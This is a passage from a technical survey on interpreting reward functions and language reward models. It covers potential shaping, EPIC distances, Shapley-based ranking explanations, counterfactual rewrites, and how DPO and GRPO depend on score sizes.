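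### Simplifying the reward before looking at it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, turn this freedom into a method. Since many reward functions are equivalent to the one a network has learned, they look for the one that is easiest to understand and display that. For a learned reward r they solve

r′ = argmin J(r̂) over all r̂ equivalent to r,

where J is a cost that is low for readable rewards. They count two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping. They leave out rescaling because their plots can handle any scale. The potential is a table with one entry per state or a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts it until J stops falling. The method needs only the outputs of the original reward model, so it works whatever the model looks like inside.

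Jenner and Gleave use two kinds of cost. The sparse cost is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The smooth cost is the average size of the change in reward from one step to the next, which favours rewards whose trend a person can follow. Each has a second version that replaces the size z with log(1 + z). They regard a low value of either cost as sufficient but not necessary for readability, and suggest showing users the results of several costs.

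In the corridor, the sparsest equivalent reward is zero everywhere, which correctly shows that the reward encourages nothing. The method did similarly well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had shaped by hand. In one 10 by 10 gridworld, the original reward was 1 in the top right corner, and they shaped it separately with the distance to the goal, minus that distance, and random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a diagonal path, although that reward is not sparse.

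Learned rewards were harder to simplify. The researchers trained some reward models on simulated preferences and others by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In the gridworlds, the models trained on preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal tended to stand out a little more. The models trained on demonstrations differed more from the true reward, in ways that shaping could not correct. Preprocessing worked better in mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The rewards became clearly simpler, especially when the simulated preferences came from a shaped reward, although some noise remained.

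The leftover noise is informative because a good enough search would find the true reward again if the model had learned a shaped version of it. Jenner and Gleave recovered simple, noise-free rewards in mountain car when they shaped the true reward by hand, so they conclude that the noise is probably an accurate picture of the learned model's errors. If so, the method worked, and shaping was not the main reason the gridworld rewards were unreadable. That limits how much the method can help with the networks people most want to understand.

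A search for sparsity can also remove too much. Suppose the environment and the agent are deterministic, and let Φ be the agent's own value function V. Along the agent's path V(s) = r + γV(s′), so the shaped reward r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 0 at every step. If we measure sparsity only on these steps, the sparsest equivalent of any reward function is a flat line. Jenner and Gleave prevented this in the gridworlds by averaging their sparsity measure over all possible moves. In mountain car they used the same kind of transitions as in their plots, which show expert trajectories. Some of the structure in those plots may have survived only because the potentials were small networks or linear functions.

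### Which changes should count as harmless?

Jenner and Gleave raise two objections to their own choice of equivalent rewards. The first is that the class of equivalent rewards is too big. Shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also says that the speed of learning depends on the choice of potential. In a large maze with a single reward at the exit, an agent that starts by moving at random may never get out, but a reward shaped by distance guides it from the first step. The shaping may fully explain why a particular agent failed to learn, but preprocessing would have removed it.

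The other objection is that the class is too small. Shaping preserves the best policy under all possible laws of motion, but a developer may care about only one environment, where many more changes preserve it. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 points or a room worth nothing. Giving 5 points in each room instead keeps the average the same, so the best policy doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They also list rescaling, arbitrary changes to the rewards of moves that can't occur, and *optimality-preserving transformations*, which cover every change that keeps the same optimal actions in a given environment.

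For each kind of data and each use, they prove which of these changes make no difference. None of the changes affects which policies are optimal in a fixed environment. If a policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their advantages, shaping and redistribution don't affect it, but rescaling does, because doubling the advantages makes it choose the best action more often. Their results for policies cover only these cases and leave open which changes preserve the order of all policies in a given environment, which would matter for the many algorithms that never reach the optimum.

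Their theorems also apply to the mountain car experiment, where simulated raters compared short fragments of behaviour with Bradley-Terry noise. With unlimited data, such comparisons determine the reward of every possible move, including any shaping. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the start would leave some shaping undetermined. So the shaping that preprocessing removed in mountain car came from the preferences, which Jenner and Gleave had shaped deliberately because human raters tend to reward partial progress. That shaping is useful information for a developer who wants to know what raters were thinking.

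Allowing more changes makes the simplified reward easier to read but riskier to rely on in other environments. If the action in the example always leads to the second room in a new environment, the original reward gives it 0 and the redistributed one gives it 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that redistribution can give any expected reward to actions whose consequences differ between the two environments. The imagined object that removes goal blocks is a similar case, since it allows a situation that never occurred in CoinFlipGoal. The potential-shaping class is a reasonable default for an audit, because audits usually take place before anyone knows where the reward will be used.

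### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A distance between reward functions can also build in this notion of equivalence. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function R by a standard representative of its class,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

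where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If somebody raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the third rises by the same amount. In the corridor, C(R) is 0 for every move. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two representatives over a sample of moves, which removes differences of scale, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have distance 0, and unrelated ones about 0.7.

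Unlike preprocessing, EPIC does not look for a readable representative, and it needs a second reward function for comparison. It could still support explanation indirectly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a researcher could interpret one reward model and extend some of the conclusions to others a short distance away. They base this on a theorem that limits regret, the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

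regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ the typical size of the true reward, and K a measure of how badly the sampled moves cover those that the two best policies would make. The guarantee can be very weak. With moves sampled uniformly in a gridworld of 100 squares and four actions, K can be as large as 40,000.

In practice the distance did better than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze and measured their distance from the true reward using moves by an agent acting at random. They also trained new agents on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved.

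| Reward | EPIC distance | True return, same maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Simulated preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In the first five rows, small distances went with good returns, even in the changed maze. The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reaches that spot, so Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than any learned reward did. On a mixture of random and expert moves, the distance rose to 0.40. A judgement that two rewards are equivalent is only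 as reliable as the sample of situations used to make it, and so is any explanation that relies on that judgement.

Later distances change what counts as equivalent or tighten the guarantee. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DARD, which accounts for the environment's dynamics, and STARC, a family of distances that give both lower and upper bounds on the loss in performance. But a small distance doesn't guarantee success in training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares successive reward functions for simulated robots with a reference reward and finds almost no relation between EPIC distance and benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. The sampled moves came from competent policies, so their coverage was narrow, and a reward can also differ from the reference in ways that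 help an agent learn. This is the "too big" objection in reverse, since rewards that EPIC places far apart may serve a developer equally well.

### Language reward models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used equivalent rewards to explain a language reward model. The nearest work uses the same ideas for other purposes. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to evaluate reward models built on networks that process images and text, and reports that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) turns explanations into rewards, using attributions that divide a sequence's reward among its steps as extra rewards along the way.

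That paper offers a proof that these per-step rewards are a form of potential shaping and therefore keep the optimal policy. Shaping requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the sequence, but the paper defines it as the sum of the attributions so far, which generally isn't 0 there. The optimal policy can still stay the same if the attributions add up exactly to the original reward minus a fixed baseline, because the per-step rewards then only rescale the total and shift it by a constant. If the attributions add up only approximately, two sequences with similar rewards could switch order.

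Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closest by subtracting each prompt's average score, although they do this to study selection and not to explain anything. When an episode has one step, EPIC's formula also subtracts an average, up to a constant. In the toy example, the average score of A, B and C is 6.83, so their centred scores are 1.17, 0.17 and −1.33. If we also subtract each property's average contribution, the 5 points for code disappear from the explanation. A's remaining 1.17 consists of 1.33 for being correct and −0.17 for length. A's length earned a full point in the raw score, but it now counts slightly against A because A is slightly shorter than the average answer.

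Preprocessing for sparsity would give a slightly different result. With one free constant per prompt, the sum of the absolute scores is lowest when we subtract the median, which is B's score of 7. A then scores 1, made up of 2 for correctness and −1 for length relative to B. Both versions are equivalent to the original for best-of-n sampling, and both drop the points for code, but they differ in how much they penalise A's length. To give equivalent rewards the same explanation, a method also needs a rule for choosing the point of comparison. If we centre on sampled answers, that point depends on the sampler, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that their results varied with the model that wrote the reference answers.

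The search can also adjust much less here than in a gridworld, where each state has its own potential. For a reward model that scores only complete responses, it can adjust only one constant per prompt, and subtracting that constant does not simplify how the model compares two answers to the same prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered responses across prompts, the subtraction also replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the responses each reward model selected.

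## The view that the ranking is what needs explaining

If we ask why answer A beat answer B, B is the point of comparison, so we don't need a separate rule for choosing one, as we would if we centred the scores.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, argue for explaining comparisons because people train and evaluate reward models on them. They say a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison, whereas the usual explanation methods need an output that a person can interpret. The idea came from work on decision-makers. A plain gradient explanation of a language model's prediction usually just highlights the word before it, so *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why the model predicted one word instead of another.

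### Comparing the toy answers

A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the margin is 1. The prompt is the largest part of A's score, but it contributes nothing to the margin because it adds 5 points to both scores. Correctness contributes 2, because it adds 2 points to A's score and none to B's. Length adds 1 point to A's score but contributes −1 to the margin, because A's 200 words earned 1 point and B's 400 words earned 2.

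A ranking keeps only the order A, B, C. To explain it, we can mask a property in every answer and see whether the order changes. If the model treats all three answers as incorrect, A drops to 6 and B comes first. If it treats all three as empty, the scores are 7, 5 and 5, and A stays first. Masking the prompt lowers every score by 5, so the order stays the same.

It matters that we mask the property in every answer. Masking length in A alone lowers its score to 7, tying it with B, so A's length seems to have kept it ahead even though B is twice as long. Masking the prompt in A alone lowers its score to 3 and puts it last, although all three answers respond to the same prompt.

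Shapley values quantify these tests. Suppose we give the model only some of the properties, and the result is 1 if A then beats B, −1 if B beats A and 0 if they tie. Correctness alone gives 1, length alone gives −1, and both together give 1. Adding correctness raises the result by 1 if we add it first and by 2 if we add it after length, an average change of 1.5. Adding length lowers the result by 1 if we add it first and leaves it unchanged if we add it after correctness, an average change of −0.5. We can do the same for A against C and B against C, and average over the pairs that matter for a given question.

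| What we explain | Prompt | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's raw score | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The margin of A over B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| A ranking above B | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A ranking first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole order | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Length raises A's raw score, hurts A against B, and has no net effect on A's first place. It also supports the overall order, because it is the only reason B beats C. These results are consistent, but each answers a different version of the question "why did the model rank the answers this way?"

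### Subtracting one explanation from another

Explaining a margin doesn't require a new method if the method is linear in the output, meaning that its attribution for a difference between two outputs is the difference between their attributions. Gradient times input, which multiplies each input value by the output's slope with respect to it, is linear because the slope of a difference is the difference of the slopes. Integrated gradients average that slope along a straight path from a baseline to the input, and averaging keeps the method linear. The Shapley value of property i is

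φᵢ(v) = Σ w_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other properties, v(S) is the output when the network sees only the properties in S, and the w_S are fixed weights. Since v appears only in sums and differences, φᵢ(v_A − v_B) = φᵢ(v_A) − φᵢ(v_B).

Anyone who has explained both raw scores in the same way can therefore explain the margin by subtraction. The hard part is deciding which parts of the two explanations to match. The toy answers can be matched on correctness and length, but the fortieth word of one real response has no counterpart in another. Without some way to match the words, the explanation of the margin is a list of A's words followed by a list of B's words with the signs reversed. Only the prompt's words appear in both inputs, and even these may not cancel in a real reward model, because the effect of a word in the prompt can depend on whether the response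 addresses it.

Matching is easy inside the network, since both runs use the same components. Nadaf's comparisons of preferred and rejected responses rely on this.

Subtracting attributions doesn't work for rankings, because whether A beats B depends on the sign of the margin, and taking a sign is not a linear operation. Subtracting the raw attributions gives 2 for correctness and −1 for length, whereas the Shapley values for A ranking above B are 1.5 and −0.5. If the model gave 0.9 points per hundred words instead of 0.5, the margin would shrink to 0.2 and length's contribution to it would go from −1 to −1.8, but the order would stay the same under every mask, so the last three rows of the table would not change. At 1.1 points per hundred words, B would come first and those rows would change abruptly.

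### Attribution for ordered lists

Search engines also use scorers to rank documents, and two groups have adapted Shapley values to explain the resulting lists. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, describe a method with these steps:

1. Choose a set of features to keep, and draw a background example from the data.
2. In every document, replace the other features with the background example's values.
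3. Let the model rank the altered documents.
4. Compare the new order with the original one, and record the similarity as a single number.
5. Repeat this for many sets and examples, and let standard software estimate the Shapley values.

The usual measure of similarity is Kendall's tau, which is the difference between the number of pairs in the same order and the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The last row of the toy table shows this calculation, using an empty, incorrect answer as the background example. Users can choose another measure, such as one that counts only pairs containing a top document, as in the row for A ranking first.

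Heuss and colleagues tested the method on an artificial hiring model whose workings they knew. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades. It then multiplies the total by 0.1 for candidates who don't meet the job requirements, unless they attended a favoured university. In one test every candidate met the requirements, so meeting them could not affect the order. Ordinary Shapley values for individual scores still gave this feature a high attribution, which is the same mistake as crediting the prompt for A's success. RankingSHAP gave it about zero. In another test the strongest candidate came from a university that the model penalised. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight in this test than in one without such a candidate.

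They also ran RankingSHAP on two public collections of search data. For the three most important features, its average error in their order of importance was 0.1 places on one collection and 0.7 on the other, compared with 2.7 and 24.1 for Shapley values of individual scores. These figures overstate the difference because the researchers had no independent record of which features mattered and instead measured error against a more exact estimate of the quantity that RankingSHAP approximates. The results show that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well and that explanations of individual scores are a poor substitute for such an estimate.

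*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) replaces Kendall's tau with NDCG, a standard measure of search quality. NDCG divides the relevance of the document in place j by log₂(j + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest sum that any order could reach. A mistake near the top therefore lowers NDCG more than one near the bottom, so NDCG would suit best-of-n sampling better than tau does.

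They want an explanation of a ranking to satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the ranking's value with all features minus its value with none.
- **Missingness:** a feature that never changes the value gets 0.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always have the same effect get the same attribution.
- **Monotonicity:** if a feature adds at least as much to every set of features in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is at least as high.

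Chowdhury and colleagues say that RankingSHAP violates all four, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits the axioms that define ordinary Shapley values. Heuss and colleagues are right, apart from sampling error, because the Shapley formula satisfies the axioms for any function v. In the toy example, the attributions for the whole order add up to 1, which is tau for the full model minus tau with everything masked, and the prompt gets exactly 0. The argument against efficiency is that tau ignores changes in the size of the output, which is true but is a reason to choose another v. The argument against missingness depends on an irrelevant feature taking up a place in the ranking, but only documents have places. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe RankingSHAP as fitting a simple ranker by minimising the square of tau. The algorithm doesn't do this, and doing so would favour a ranker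 whose order was unrelated to the original.

The choice between tau and NDCG matters for reward models. NDCG requires a relevance value for every document. If the values come from people, the method explains why a ranking is good, and a feature that the model relies on but that doesn't improve the ranking gets little credit. If nobody has labelled the documents, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest inferring relevance from the ranker's own scores. In a reward model, that would bring back the free constant. With relevance values of 8, 7 and 5.5, swapping A and B lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.976. Without the 5 points that each response gets for code, the same swap lowers it to 0.918. If all the scores are negative, as they often are in reward models, a wrong order can get an NDCG above 1.

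In tests on search engines, RankSHAP did better than RankingSHAP. Chowdhury and colleagues gave each word an attribution, kept the top seven words for each query, and ranked the documents by the total attribution of those words in each. For ten documents and a ranker based on the language model BERT, RankSHAP's ranking had a tau of 0.59 with the original, compared with 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.12 for random attributions. A tau of 0.59 means that about 80 percent of document pairs were in the same order in both rankings. With 100 documents, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39, or about 70 percent of pairs.

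This test doesn't quite fit either method. If a ranker penalises a word, removing the word changes the order, so both methods tend to give the word a positive attribution. The test then moves documents containing the word up when it should move them down.

The researchers also showed 30 people sets of five passages with charts of word attributions, and asked them to order the passages and guess the query. Their orders had an average tau of 0.56 with the original when they saw RankSHAP's charts, 0.52 with RankingSHAP's and 0.23 with random ones. Their guesses had similarity scores of 0.69, 0.58 and 0.30 respectively. Charts from either method helped with both tasks, but the choice between the methods mattered more for guessing the query than for ordering the passages.

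### Rewriting the responses

Search researchers can match documents by deleting a word such as "honey" from every page. Reward models respond to qualities such as correctness and politeness, which no single word expresses. Jiang and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite responses to change 15 such attributes, including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then edits the response around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If the edit reverses the reward model's preference, it is a *counterfactual*, and they count the attribute as strongly relevant. If the preference stays the same, the edit is a *semifactual*, and they count the attribute as only weakly relevant.

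The researchers applied this to three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and three datasets. They could reverse the ranking both by worsening one response and by improving the other in 69 percent of comparisons about harmlessness, 80 percent of those about helpfulness and 33 percent of those from HelpSteer2. Two methods whose edits did not target an attribute produced both kinds of reversal in at most 26 percent of comparisons on any dataset.

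The share of comparisons reversed by edits to each attribute gives a profile of each model. On the harmlessness data, one model's preferences were especially sensitive to edits that made the preferred response more harmful. It was the only one of the three models trained on those data, which is good evidence that the method can detect a real difference.

In one example, two models both preferred a response that withheld private details about a phone number's owner. Jiang and colleagues conclude that only one did so out of concern for privacy, because edits to assertiveness and relevance also changed the other's preference. But edits to how the response handled sensitive information reversed both models' preferences, so the second model may have responded to privacy as well as to assertiveness and relevance.

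The researchers also used the method to find a flaw, which they then tested separately. GPT-4o often made responses less appropriate by inserting "the hell" into questions such as "What do you mean?" The largest of the three small models scored the rude version higher in 75 percent of 110 such cases. Two much stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30 and 15 percent.

A reversal depends on the gap between the responses as well as on the attribute. Making A incorrect lowers its score by 2 points, which is enough to put it behind B but not behind C. Correctness is therefore strongly relevant to one comparison and weakly relevant to the other, although it contributes 2 points to both. GPT-4o also has instructions to make the rewritten response better or worse overall than the other response, so some reversals may reflect changes beyond the named attribute.

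*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that proposes explanations based on concrete differences between two responses, such as a correct fact or added structure, instead of starting from a fixed list of attributes. It then edits responses to add or remove the feature, and accepts the explanation if the reward rises when the feature is added and falls when it is removed.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal directly with unintended changes. They want to estimate the average effect of a property on the reward, with everything else about the response held fixed. The difference in average score between responses with the property and those without it also reflects everything else that differs between the two groups, including their prompts. If correct answers were more common for coding questions, the toy model's 5 points for code would inflate the apparent effect of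 correctness. Rewriting each response avoids this, because both versions answer the same prompt and C(x) cancels.

Rewriting causes a different problem, because it can change more than the intended feature. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a film review full of typing errors begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also corrects the errors, and the score rises to −5.6. Beginning with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then have GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This version also scores −5.6, so the comparison between the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

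In general, with Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that sets the property to w (1 for present, 0 for absent), they compute

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the property,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't,

and average over all responses. They prove that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else.

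To test the method, the researchers added typing errors only to reviews beginning with a vowel. As errors became more frequent, the simple estimate and the one based on a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate based on two rewrites stayed close to it. The method also gave a near-zero effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. For several leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than the simple estimate did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long responses may come from the way people measured it.

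RATE averages differences in reward, so it explains margins. It doesn't show how often a property changes which response wins. Applying it to wins and losses would usually violate the second assumption, because a typing error is more likely to change the winner when the scores are close.

### Ranking every one-word answer

Rankings also let researchers compare scorers that use different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the test described earlier, which scores every token as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They applied it to ten leading reward models, scoring about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma. The average score ranged from −30.4 in one model to 16.6 in another, and the variance from less than 0.001 to about 12. These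 numbers are little help in judging whether two models agree, so the researchers compared the models' token rankings using Kendall's tau.

The models' orders were all positively correlated but differed considerably. Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to have similar orders. The underlying language model also seemed to matter, but its effect was weak once the researchers accounted for how close the models were on the leaderboard. They couldn't determine from this analysis where the differences came from, because ten models form only 45 pairs and each model appears in nine of them.

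The ends of the lists revealed patterns that ordinary test pairs might miss. Of the two models that favoured "Love" and "Freedom", the Gemma model ranked words for murder and sexual violence lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also ranked some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", very low. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear unusually often in the responses that annotators reject as unsafe.

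Some of the study's other findings needed the scores themselves, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with positive sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the steeper slope moved to the negative words on average, though only five models showed this clearly. More common words also tended to score higher, in some models even after the researchers accounted for sentiment.

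In their 2026 paper on value biases, Christian and colleagues compared models built on Gemma and Llama using 263 words that psychologists had classified as about achievement or relationships. The difference described earlier also appeared at the top of the lists. On average, the ten best answers included five about relationships and none about achievement in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement in Llama-based models.

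Asking for both the best and the worst thing is a useful check on whether a high rank reflects a value. For words about achievement and relationships, the difference between the model families reversed between the two kinds of question, as expected if the ranks reflect values. The results for words about moral concerns were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both kinds of question, which might reflect a preference for the words themselves and not a view that authority is good.

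The researchers trained their own models, built on Gemma and Llama, to test whether preference data can remove the inherited difference, and ranked the vocabulary after every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap, but the same number did not close the gap between models built on Qwen, another family of language models, and the other two. A released pair of models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training had deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities. The researchers' own training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full training might remove more of the difference.

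### Gradients, candidate sets and near-ties

A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient of a ranking is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. Gradient-based attribution therefore can't show which inputs affect the ranking. Masking and rewriting avoid this problem, but they can take a lot of computation. Chowdhury and colleagues used up to 5,000 masked samples for each explanation. With 5,000 samples, a reward model that scores ten responses separately would need 50,000 runs per explanation.

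For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry probability σ(margin) can serve as a smooth version of the result. Its gradient is the margin's gradient with every component multiplied by the same positive number, so each input keeps the same share of the explanation. For longer lists, smooth versions of NDCG make gradients possible by depending on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Ranking explanations also depend on which candidates are in the list. With only A and B, length gets −0.5, but adding C changes this to 0.33. The problem is more serious for a list of every token, most of which no model would give as an answer. Christian and colleagues met it when they compared two language models by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities p and q that the models gave each token. Tokens that neither model would ever produce had some of the largest differences. They therefore multiplied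 the difference by the average probability, giving

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

On this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma one, and "Love" was almost at the opposite end of the ranking. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested.

Defenders of the ranking view can reply that which response gets chosen also depends on the candidates. Best-of-n sampling picks from a particular set of responses, and an explanation should use that set or responses from the same source. The set also determines when the points for code should count. If a developer pools the three coding answers with the cooking answer, masking the prompt in every answer changes the order, so the prompt matters to the ranking. It should matter when a filter compares answers across prompts.

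Finally, a ranking doesn't show how close two scores are. When the toy model adds 0.9 points per hundred words, for example, A leads by only 0.2. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. It counts an edit as a semifactual whether the edit raises the preferred response's score or brings that response almost level with its rival.

The usual remedy is to report the margin alongside the order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 predicts that annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer 55 percent of the time, while a lead of 1 predicts 73 percent. This difference is irrelevant when picking the best of three answers, but reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction, so in that setting the order alone leaves out part of what the scorer does.

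## The view that the size of the score matters too

Several uses of a scorer depend on how far apart the scores are, and some also depend on how high they are. On this view, an explanation should start from how the scores are used and cover everything about them that could change the result.

### What each use ignores

The table compares how three changes to the scores would affect common uses. A developer could make a different change for each prompt. "Bending" means any other change that keeps the scores in the same order within each prompt, such as turning 8, 7 and 5.5 into 8, 7 and 1.

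| Use | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Group-normalised training (GRPO) | no effect | no effect | changes the result |
| Training on raw scores with a drift penalty | no effect | changes the result | changes the result |
| Keeping the best answers from a pool of prompts | changes the result | changes the result | changes the result |
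| Fixed pass mark | changes the result | changes the result | changes the result |

Pools and pass marks compare answers to different prompts, so changing the scores for one prompt but not another can change which answers they keep. If a developer applies the same order-preserving change to the scores for all prompts, a pool keeps the same answers. A pass mark does too, if the developer changes the mark in the same way.

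### Training with a drift penalty

When developers train a chatbot on raw scores, the penalty for drifting from its starting point, π_ref, is usually β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known formula for the best possible policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

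where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(C(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. Nothing else cancels. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), so two reward models that lead to the same best policy can differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt.

Suppose A scores 8, B scores 7, β is 1, and the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer at the start. After ideal training, it is e^(8−7), or about 2.7, times as likely to give A as B. If all the scores double, it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to give A, although the ranking and any explanation of it stay the same.

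A defender of the ranking view could reply that developers can undo the doubling by also doubling β, which they choose by trial and error anyway. This is a good reason not to explain the unit of a reward model's scores. But the relative sizes of the margins still need explaining, because no choice of β can undo a change that doubles the margins for questions about code but not for questions about cooking, or one that widens A's lead over B but not B's lead over C.

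Developers can also change these sizes deliberately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example in which annotators would prefer answer D to a good reference answer 99 percent of the time, and answer E 99.9 percent of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores makes E about 10 times as likely relative to D as it was before, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. The researchers replace the score with

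u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This keeps the order but reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01.

They tested the change by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. At every level of drift, models trained on the transformed scores beat the starting model more often than models trained on the raw scores did, according to two separate evaluators. Models trained on the raw scores also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Since both sets of scores rank the answers to each prompt identically, the ranking can't explain these differences.

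Two control experiments agree with the table. Subtracting r_ref(x) without applying log σ made no difference to the results, as expected, since it shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same constant. Applying log σ without subtracting r_ref(x) made the results worse. Log σ bends the scores around zero, and zero has no fixed meaning for a model trained on comparisons.

The same work shows that even best-of-n sampling can depend on the size of the scores when developers add up those of several reward models. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, so they tie. After the transformation, the balanced answer has the higher sum, even though each reward model's ranking stays the same.

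### Scores relative to a group

Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt. It then replaces each score with an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones, and larger advantages push harder. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. But developers may add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, so rescaling can matter slightly when the scores are almost equal.

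Bending the scores can change the advantages considerably. Suppose A, B and C form a group, and only C's score varies:

| C's score | A's advantage | B's advantage | C's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | −1.40 |
| 6.9 | 1.41 | −0.60 | −0.81 |

The order is A, B, C in every row. But lowering C to 1 more than triples the push towards B, and raising it to 6.9 turns that push into a push away. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one less would give B 0.13 and 0.44 in the top two rows.)

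We can divide an answer's advantage among its properties by taking the points for each property, subtracting the group's average for that property, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the original group, B's advantage of 0.16 consists of −0.65 for being incorrect and 0.81 for being long. Training is therefore pushing towards a wrong answer because of its length, which the small total doesn't show. If C instead scores 1 because the model deducts 4.5 points for an insult, B's advantage of 0.54 consists of 0.49 for not containing an insult, −0.22 for being incorrect and 0.27 for length. Most of the push towards B then comes from the insult in C, which no comparison of A with B would reveal.

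Groups of two answers are an exception, because only the ranking matters. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer in such a group always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used larger groups, with 64 answers per question.

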